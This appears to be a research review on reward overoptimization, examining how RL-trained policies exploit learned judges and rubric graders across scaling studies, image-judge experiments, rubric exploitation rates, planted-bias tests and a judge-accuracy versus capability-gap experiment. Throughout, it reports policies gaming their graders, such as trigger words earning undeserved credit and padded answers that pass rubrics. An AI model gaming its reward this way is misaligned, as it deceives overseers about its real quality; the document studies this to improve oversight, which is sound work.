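A small judge and a large one were about equally useful early in a reinforcement-learning run. The large judge's advantage appeared only after the policy had moved some distance from its starting point, so short runs can greatly understate how much judge size matters in longer ones.

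Gao and colleagues suggest a reason for this pattern. If the judge's errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, selecting for high scores would partly select for lucky errors, but the gold reward would still rise by a fixed share of the rise in proxy reward:

gold variance / (gold variance + error variance)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But the gold reward eventually fell in the experiments, so there must have been another cause. They think it was mainly that optimisation led the policy to write answers unlike those the judge had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. On this reading, the decline in β means that larger judges are better at handling unfamiliar answers. The strong-judge argument depends on something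 close to this, because a policy in training keeps producing unfamiliar answers.

If β falls by a constant amount per tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and a judge with β at zero would have no peak. A judge that copied the 6-billion-parameter gold model exactly would have no overoptimization in this experiment by definition, since its score would be the gold reward, but it would also have all the gold model's mistakes, including its preference for the pothole. The trend in β therefore partly measures how well one GPT-3 model can copy another, and doesn't by itself predict that a big enough judge would be safe. The researchers say their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, and warn that errors shared between reward models might make the synthetic results unrepresentative.

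With the judge fixed at 12 million parameters, training it on more labelled pairs also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 pairs, judges of every size performed close to chance. Larger judges didn't need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, although the 2022 version of the paper adds that this contradicts other internal findings. The researchers also suspected that two judges with equal error on held-out pairs would resist optimization equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or from data, and found weak evidence for this.

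At any distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have. According to the paper, this result may depend on the training settings.

### A larger policy did not exploit the judge more

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy exploits the judge more, as it should if exploitation depends on the capability gap. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimising each against the 12-million-parameter judge and the 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same size.

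The researchers had expected the larger policy to reach its peak sooner. After the same number of steps, it had also moved less far than the smaller policy, so KL divergence wasn't hiding faster progress. One explanation they offer is that this kind of training mostly reweights behaviour the starting policy already has, and that a larger starting policy imitates the human-written answers more faithfully but doesn't optimize against the judge any harder.

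Taken at face value, these results count against the idea that a judge's lead over the policy protects it. Overoptimization depended clearly on the judge's quality but hardly changed when the policy was five times larger. This suggests that a large judge helps because it judges well, whichever policy it is judging. However, two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. Later experiments with rubric graders, and one designed to separate a judge's accuracy from its lead over the policy, test this more directly.

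The study's judges also ranged much further below the policy in size than above it. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the smallest judge had 400 times fewer, while the largest had only 2.5 times as many. The study therefore mostly measured how judges weaker than the policy fail. Its formulas may well describe much stronger judges too, but it didn't test any.

Another limit is that the policies weren't capable of actively manipulating their judge, so Gao and colleagues didn't expect their results to capture cases where a policy does. They warn that the formulas may break down once models can. This matters particularly for the policy-size result, because being larger may not help a policy until it can reason about its judge, and might then help a lot.

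### Replacing the judge as training goes on

The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of what developers would gain by training a new judge from time to time. Suppose they divide the total distance d into k equal stretches and collect fresh labels for a new judge before each one. A single stretch then earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them earn

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

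Using k judges in turn, rather than one throughout, adds βd log k to the policy's gain over a distance d. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3, a policy that moves a distance of 10 gains 3.1 against one judge and about 7.3 against four in turn. The peak moves to k times its original distance, so five judges would move it from 10.3 to about 52, nearly as far as lowering β to 0.2 did.

The formula assumes that α and β are the same for each new judge and that the distances add up. Some evidence supports adding the distances, because without a penalty the square root of the KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Constant coefficients are harder to defend. Each new judge has to tell apart answers from a policy that has already learned to score well with the previous judges, which may be more difficult than the first judge's task.

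The formula also can't hold for very large k, since it would predict unlimited reward if the judge were replaced often enough. This happens because the curve's slope is infinite at the start, and Gao and colleagues say the law must fail below some minimum distance. They didn't run the experiment. They also note that retraining doesn't reduce the losses already included in α, such as the effect of selecting for lucky errors.

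### How far the labels can take a judge

A trained judge can be limited by its labels as well as its size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how far it makes sense to optimise against a judge trained on M comparisons.

In their model, every possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and nobody knows anything about those qualities beyond the M comparisons. Only a fraction p of the possible answers are relevant to any given question. If the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, the average gain in quality can't exceed

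σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Each part of the formula has a simple explanation. Shifting a policy by K nats can raise the average of a bell-curve quantity by at most σ√(2K), however well informed the shift is. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average, so nobody can reliably do better than that using only the labelled answers. The paper concludes that K should grow with log(pM). Less optimisation than this wastes information in the labels, and more risks overoptimisation.

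Because of the logarithm and the square root, extra labels raise the ceiling set by the data very slowly. Even if every labelled answer were relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 37%. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats of extra optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label answers written by a 4-billion-parameter policy, and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each judge, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. With the smallest judge and clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which was right from that judge's data. For the two larger judges, √(log M) fitted better than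 log M. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that the returns to labelling shrink very fast.

The results held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a mathematical reweighting of the same answers, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They also held, slightly less neatly, when noise changed about a third of the labels. But the researchers didn't train a policy in these experiments, so no policy could change its behaviour in the stages that the stepping-stone argument requires. They also didn't test a judge larger than the policy.

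The theoretical ceiling applies to a judge of any size if its knowledge comes entirely from the comparisons. Making such a judge larger would eventually stop helping. When M is zero, the formula allows no gain, but developers do improve policies with prompted judges that have had no preference training. These judges have learned a great deal about good and bad answers from reading text. The theoretical model leaves out this prior knowledge, which is a large part of what people mean by a strong judge.

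### Image judges of up to 26 billion parameters

The largest judges in these scaling studies graded images. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare a new image with a reference image made from the same prompt. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better.

They used these judges to train image generators with ReFL. This method calculates how small changes to the image would raise the frozen judge's score and adjusts the generator to produce those changes, whereas GRPO reinforces samples that scored well. With ReFL, the generator doesn't have to find an exploit by chance, because the judge's gradients lead towards it. In that respect, ReFL is a harder test of a judge than ordinary reinforcement learning.

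People scored the images out of 100 on whether they contained the key elements of 240 prompts. The table gives those scores for two generators, along with each judge's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training data and on pairs from other public datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, other data | Seedream-3.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
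| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

This is good evidence that larger judges train better generators, especially since humans evaluated the final results. Seedream-3.0 improved more than ten times as much with the 26-billion-parameter judge as with the 1-billion-parameter one. The benefit of size varies a lot between generators, though, and FLUX.1-dev achieved more than half of its total improvement with the smallest judge.

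Wu and colleagues also write that their experiments prove that their large judges resist reward hacking. They base this claim on a separate measurement, how much the judge's scores varied over windows of 1,000 training iterations. With the small judges, the variation shrank almost to nothing late in training, while with the 26-billion-parameter judge it stayed large. They interpret low variation as a sign that the generator has collapsed into making uniform images that reliably score well, and high variation as a sign that it is still exploring.

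A collapse of that kind would produce a narrow spread, but so would any high average score, because the score is a probability and can't go above 1. If a generator averages 0.98, the standard deviation of its scores can be at most 0.14, whether its images are good or merely exploit the judge. A wide spread might mean that the judge is hard to fool, that it is inconsistent, or that the generator hasn't yet learned to satisfy it. Evidence of hacking would be a judge's score that kept rising during a run while human ratings fell, but the claim doesn't rest on such a comparison. Both generators improved somewhat even with the smallest judge, so the human ratings don't show that any judge did net harm. Seedream-3.0 improved very little with the small judges, and exploitation is one of several possible reasons.

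A comparison with a smaller generator doesn't suggest that a wider capability gap brings larger gains. Seedream-3.0 Lite has about a fifth as many parameters as the full model. When the judge grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, the full model's score rose by 3.2 points and the Lite model's by 1.8. The gap was wider for the Lite model, at least in relative size, but the larger judge helped it less. Perhaps the Lite model couldn't draw the images that the better judge rewarded.

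### Varying judge and policy together

Judge size mattered less in language-model experiments by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), who found that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes, and it was right on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled the pairs used to train the smaller judges.

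Training used online direct preference optimization. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge read them in both orders and picked the better one, and an update made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. A full run covered about 90,000 prompts, or about 180,000 stories, roughly a thirtieth of the number of answers DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote.

The researchers used the gold judge's verdicts to give each policy an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They built answer-only judges, which name the better story immediately, and reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first.

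With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the best gold rating was 1488 with a judge of the same size, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The gap between the last two means that the gold judge would prefer the better policy's story about 73% of the time. Increasing the judge's size therefore still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. The pattern was less consistent for reasoning judges, where the best rating was 1507 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1451 with the 14-billion-parameter one. Across all the runs, a fitted line gives a gain of about 136 Elo points for each doubling of an answer-only judge's size and about 116 for each doubling of a reasoning judge's size.

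But this doesn't show that larger judges are harder to exploit. Runs lasted about 460 steps, and the six best combinations of judge and policy all reached their highest rating between steps 420 and 460, so most of them may still have been improving when training stopped. A better rating at that point could mean that the policy learned faster from the judge, or that the judge would take longer to exploit.

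Overoptimization was much clearer with the smaller reasoning judge. When a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size, its gold rating peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 502 by step 460, while its rating from the training judge rose from 1808 to 1972. These ratings come from separately fitted scales, so only the changes are comparable, and the 803 can't be compared with the ratings above. The gold ratings were also noisy: ten steps before the end, this policy's rating was 577. With the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the same policy reached its best rating only at steps 460 and 440, respectively. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger judge delays the peak, though each combination was run only once.

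The effect of policy size was less reassuring than in 2022. Against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end of the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. This fits the idea that a policy exploits a judge sooner as it approaches and then exceeds the judge's capability. But against the answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450 and finished with the highest rating in the study. A narrow capability gap evidently didn't guarantee an early peak, and the kind of judge mattered at least as much.

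Whether a developer should put more parameters into the judge or the policy also depends on the kind of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total, answer-only training did better with an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge (1645, averaged over the five best snapshots) than with the sizes swapped (1513). With reasoning judges, the larger judge did better (1488) than the larger policy (1402).

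Accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict which judge would train the better policy. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges at every size, yet the answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their policies also fell less from peak to finish, by an average of 60 Elo points, compared with 130 for the reasoning judges. In a separate test, Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one reasoning judge during its training. The copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports only a weak correlation between reward models' benchmark scores and the performance of the policies optimised against them. These results count against the earlier suspicion that equally accurate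 judges are equally robust. In RewardDance, accuracy on unfamiliar data followed the final outcome more closely than accuracy on familiar data, which suggests testing judges on answers unlike those they learned from.

The advantage of the answer-only judges may not be real, though. They learned by a different method from the reasoning judges, so reasoning may not explain the difference. A bigger concern is that the gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share weaknesses with the judges it favours. Raychev and colleagues checked by asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from answer-only training 42 times, about what chance would produce.

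The gold ratings also appear to have missed how repetitive the stories were. The researchers looked at stories that the 4-billion-parameter policy wrote at its highest-rated point, after training with an answer-only judge of its own size, and 94% had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't easily notice this repetition, and making the judge larger wouldn't let it see the other stories.

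## Rubric grading with a weak and a strong judge

Scaling studies can show that a policy has fooled its judge, but usually not how. Rubric grading reveals more, because the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used it to compare a weak judge with a strong one while keeping the rest of the training the same. Their May 2026 results are among the best evidence that a strong judge limits exploitation, but they also show a problem that a stronger judge can't fix.

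### Two judges and a panel

The researchers used GRPO to train the policy, the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released OpenAI model. A medical run went through 12,519 questions five times and generated 16 answers to each question each time, or about a million answers. That is about 60 times as many as in Wang's longest runs and a fifth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated.

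A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the gold reward. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

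The panel makes mistakes too. The researchers compared all five models with pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so the panel is presumably wrong in some of the cases where they disagree. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, but that difference mattered a lot in training.

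### The exploitation rate

As the judge's score rises during training, the policy deserves some of the new credit but not all of it. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 questions per subject every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the judge marks it as met now but didn't at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject, with each criterion counted by its weight:

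exploitation rate = (newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects) / (all newly credited weight)

As an invented example, take the question about ibuprofen and warfarin again, with a rubric of five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding | 5 | Not met | Met | All reject |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 3 | Not met | Met | All accept |
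| Names two warning signs of bleeding | 2 | Not met | Met | Two reject, one accepts |
| Says to check with a doctor | 2 | Met | Met | All accept |
| Gives a safe dose of paracetamol | 3 | Not met | Not met | All reject |

The judge has newly credited the first three criteria, which have a total weight of 10, so its score has risen from 2/15 to 12/15. The whole panel rejects only the first, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The warning signs don't count as exploitation because one panel model accepted them. If rejection by a majority were enough, the rate would be 70%, which is why the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

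### Results with each judge

| Judge | Medical exploitation rate | Science exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy improved at first under the weak judge. Its medical score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end of the run, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

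The medical policies gave a similar result on 1,000 HealthBench questions. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and neither judge took part.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 200 steps, the two policies stayed within about 0.01 of each other. The policy with the weak judge then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the policy with the strong judge improved until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that a better judge's advantage appears late. Each combination ran only once, so chance may account for some of the difference, but the exploitation rates followed the same pattern in both subjects.

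Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In every run, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

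### The same mistakes, less often

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits, and GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as GPT-OSS-120B. They used language models to diagnose each one and sort it by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that covered only some of them. In 35%, the judge assumed something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic, as in the original ibuprofen example.

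These proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training, which gives no support to the idea that a strong judge's remaining blind spots are too obscure for a small policy to find by chance. The policy kept finding them, but they earned it reward less often. The categories are broad, however, so they could hide differences between the judges.

The strong judge may give undeserved credit too rarely for a policy to learn to exploit it. Suppose mentioning a topic without making the required claim earns credit half the time with the weak judge, but only one time in 14 with the strong one. With the strong judge, a policy that can make the claim will nearly always score better by making it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a similar controlled experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. A policy learned to write a trigger word that reliably earned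 undeserved credit, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

### Larger policies and other grading methods

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and kept GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. If the weak judge had failed because it was too close to the policy in capability, the larger policies should have exploited it more.

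Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found no steady effect of policy size either. They trained policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold score peaked and then declined for all three sizes, and it fell most for the 4-billion-parameter policy in both medicine and science. Like the policy-size comparison in 2022, these results suggest that the judge's own reliability matters more than how much stronger it is than the policy. But neither team tried different policy sizes against a strong judge, where a larger policy might find exploits that a smaller one can't.

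A judge that is strong in one set-up can be a poor choice in another. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used the same two judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy in *Judging the Judges* (2026). They asked for one overall mark per answer with no explanation, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges explain each verdict. After 100 steps, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322. In a separate test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached the limit, compared with 43% from the one trained with GPT-4o-mini.

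This is weaker evidence against GPT-OSS-120B than it looks. Each run produced only 6,400 answers, and GPT-4o-mini, which was the training judge for one of the policies, also graded the test. When Liu and colleagues regraded some of the policies' answers with a model from a different family, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.339 to 0.308, but they didn't regrade the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The large number of long answers is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that GPT-OSS-120B is harder to exploit when it has to check criteria one by one.

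Other experiments also found that a bigger judge isn't always better at grading with rubrics. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge or a proprietary frontier model produced policies of similar quality. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge used a probe to read a score from its own internal activity, and the larger one wrote out its verdicts.

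### What a rubric leaves out

Even with the strong judge, the medical policy got worse in ways that its rubrics hardly measured. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel models answers from before and after training. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they graded without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show where the answers had declined.

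| | Untrained | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's score on the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and contained more false claims. The researchers note that this is a correlation, and that they didn't test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline.

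The ibuprofen rubric shows why a stronger judge can't solve this. Suppose answer A meets criteria worth 10 of the 15 points and contains nothing false. Answer B meets all five criteria but also recommends turmeric capsules as a safe alternative, even though they may increase the risk of bleeding with warfarin. No criterion covers turmeric, so a perfect judge gives A 0.67 and B 1.00. The judge may be able to recognize that the advice is dangerous, but its task is to grade only the five criteria, and it does so correctly.

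The total error can be split into two parts:

judge's score − true quality = (judge's score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − true quality)

A stronger judge reduces the first part but not the second, which depends only on the rubric and the answer and so would remain even if the judge never made a mistake. Asking for an overall mark gives the judge some freedom to penalise faults that the rubric doesn't list, but that didn't prevent the very long answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

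Reducing the first part is still worthwhile. When GPT-5.4 alone graded all four runs without the rubric, the policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B had declined less than those trained with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and 2.3 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 with the strong judge and 1.7 with the weak one.

The comparison without rubrics has its own bias, because the graders were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Nobody checked whether doctors would share the graders' preferences. The lower ratings for factual correctness are still worrying, and they affect how to interpret the HealthBench results, since HealthBench also uses rubrics. Training with the strong judge raised the policy's HealthBench score by almost half, but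 without the rubrics the panel rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly below the untrained policy's (4.41 against 4.64).

### Whether a flat rate means the judge is safe

On a strict reading, an exploitation rate of 15–28% means that GPT-OSS-120B was exploitable in practice. The policy wrote answers that the judge overrated, and GRPO reinforced some of them. But the rate would not be zero even if the policy had stopped learning, because each test uses freshly sampled answers, which meet slightly different criteria and trigger different mistakes by the judge. If an unchanged policy meets 40 criteria that it missed last time, and the judge newly credits it with another 10 by mistake, the exploitation rate is 20%.

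A rough calculation suggests that most of the strong judge's exploitation rate in medicine reflects its ordinary grading errors. The panel credited the untrained policy with about 29% of the rubric weight. Given its error rates, GPT-OSS-120B would have credited about 31%, and about 16% of that credit would have been wrong. Its exploitation rate during training was 15–21%, so new credits were wrong about as often as those before training. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 31% of credit wrong before training, and its exploitation rate reached 65%.

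So the flat trend is stronger evidence of safety than the level is of danger. For a 7-billion-parameter policy writing about a million answers, the way GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubric was close to unexploitable in practice, though the rubric itself was clearly exploitable.

A longer run could change this. The HealthBench score levelled off after step 350, which might mean that the policy had learned all it could, or that it was near a peak and about to decline. Yang and colleagues trained some of their policies for longer, but only with the weak judge. Their 8-billion-parameter science policy fell 22 points from its peak by step 600.

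*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how long exploits can take to appear. In its test environment, CHERRL, a 27-billion-parameter judge scored a 4-billion-parameter policy, and a second copy of the judge added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The researchers tested four features (particular words, kind closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format) on two sets of tasks, for a total of eight planted biases. The policy learned to exploit six of them, taking between 68 and 478 steps. It never found the other two, probably because the features were rare in answers to those tasks.

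On each set of tasks, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature it favored already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, kind closing phrases were about equally common in good and bad answers, and the policy began exploiting that bias at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy began exploiting that bias at step 460. Rewarding good answers can therefore make an exploit spread faster or slower before the policy has learned to seek the bonus.

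Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus, which a stronger judge might reduce, but didn't compare judges of different strengths. On HealthBench, they cut the bonus for a particular phrase from 1.0 to 0.3, and the phrase reached 20% of high-scoring answers at step 139 instead of step 80. With the same cut on the other tasks, the rigid format reached 20% at step 171 instead of step 169. A judge that overrates an exploit by less may therefore only delay it, unless the judge also overrates it less consistently. In another study, an 8-billion-parameter policy did learn to fool GPT-OSS-120B.

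## An experiment separating judge accuracy from the capability gap

A larger judge makes fewer mistakes and is also further ahead of the policy. If it is harder to fool, either difference could be the reason. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the lead matters, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". But Gao and colleagues found that a policy five times larger did not overoptimize any more than the smaller one, which suggests that the lead doesn't matter.

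The two explanations lead to different advice. If the capability gap prevents exploitation, a mediocre judge is safe with a weak enough policy, and a good judge becomes less safe as the policy improves. If the judge's accuracy prevents exploitation, a mediocre judge is unsafe even with a very weak policy.

Experiments with a single policy can't separate judge accuracy from the capability gap, because any improvement in the judge also widens the gap. Wang crossed several judges with two policies. In this design, the gap between a weak policy and a middling judge can be wider than the gap between a stronger policy and a good judge. The middling judge should then resist exploitation for at least as long as the good judge if the gap is what matters, but for less time if accuracy is.

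### Twelve pairings

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After initial training on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2 families. The judges saw no reference answers and gave each verdict in a single word, without reasoning. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

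Four control runs used the same recipe but rewarded correct answers. In these runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on a larger set of 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which could be chance. When a judge supplied the reward, no pairing's average accuracy ever rose by more than 4 points, which is also close to what chance could produce.

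So there was no clear early period in which the judges' rewards improved the policies' best answers. Wang instead measured how quickly, and how far, the policies learned to get wrong answers accepted, using a quantity called the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (false-positive rate now − false-positive rate at the start) / (1 − false-positive rate at the start)

The fooled fraction is 0 at the start and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has a fooled fraction of 0.5, because the share it rejects has halved from 80% to 40%.

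### Measuring the gap

Wang measured each judge's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a judge scores two right answers 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones 0.8 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. AUC doesn't depend on the pass mark, so it allows a fair comparison between a lenient judge and a strict one.

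The capability gap is then

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. For the two most important pairings, the calculation is:

- 0.5-billion-parameter policy, 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge: logit(0.844) − logit(0.33) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40
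- 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge: logit(0.873) − logit(0.61) = 1.93 − 0.45 = 1.48 (1.49 before rounding)

Telling right answers from wrong ones is a different skill from solving problems, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the judge and the policy are equally capable. The gap is useful mainly for comparing pairings. Wang introduced this measure after seeing the results, but it puts the two pairings in the same order as parameter counts do. The judge is 6.3 times as large as the policy in the first pairing and 4.9 times as large in the second.

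### The wider gap gave less protection

The fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps in the first pairing and about 90 in the second. The policy facing the wider gap therefore reached that level about 3.5 times as fast, contrary to the gap explanation. Each pairing had four runs, and the slowest run in the first (34 steps) was faster than the fastest run in the second (51 steps).

The 3.5 figure is somewhat fragile, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction levelled off just below 0.5 and one of its four runs never reached the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratio is 2.6. Another comparison that Wang planned in advance gave the same qualitative result, with the smaller policy fooling a 1.5-billion-parameter judge (gap 1.76) about 1.9 times sooner than the larger policy fooled a 3-billion-parameter one (gap 0.99).

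| Policy | Judge | Gap | AUC | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.75 | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.37 | 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 2.38 | 0.842 | 23.0 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 2.29 | 0.829 | 17.2 | 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 1.87 | 0.762 | 18.7 | 0.83 | 11% |
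| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 1.86 | 0.759 | 12.9 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.41 | 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.65 | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.41 | 0.702 | 18.0 | 0.98 | 47% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 0.39 | 0.697 | 34.4 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.97 | 43% |

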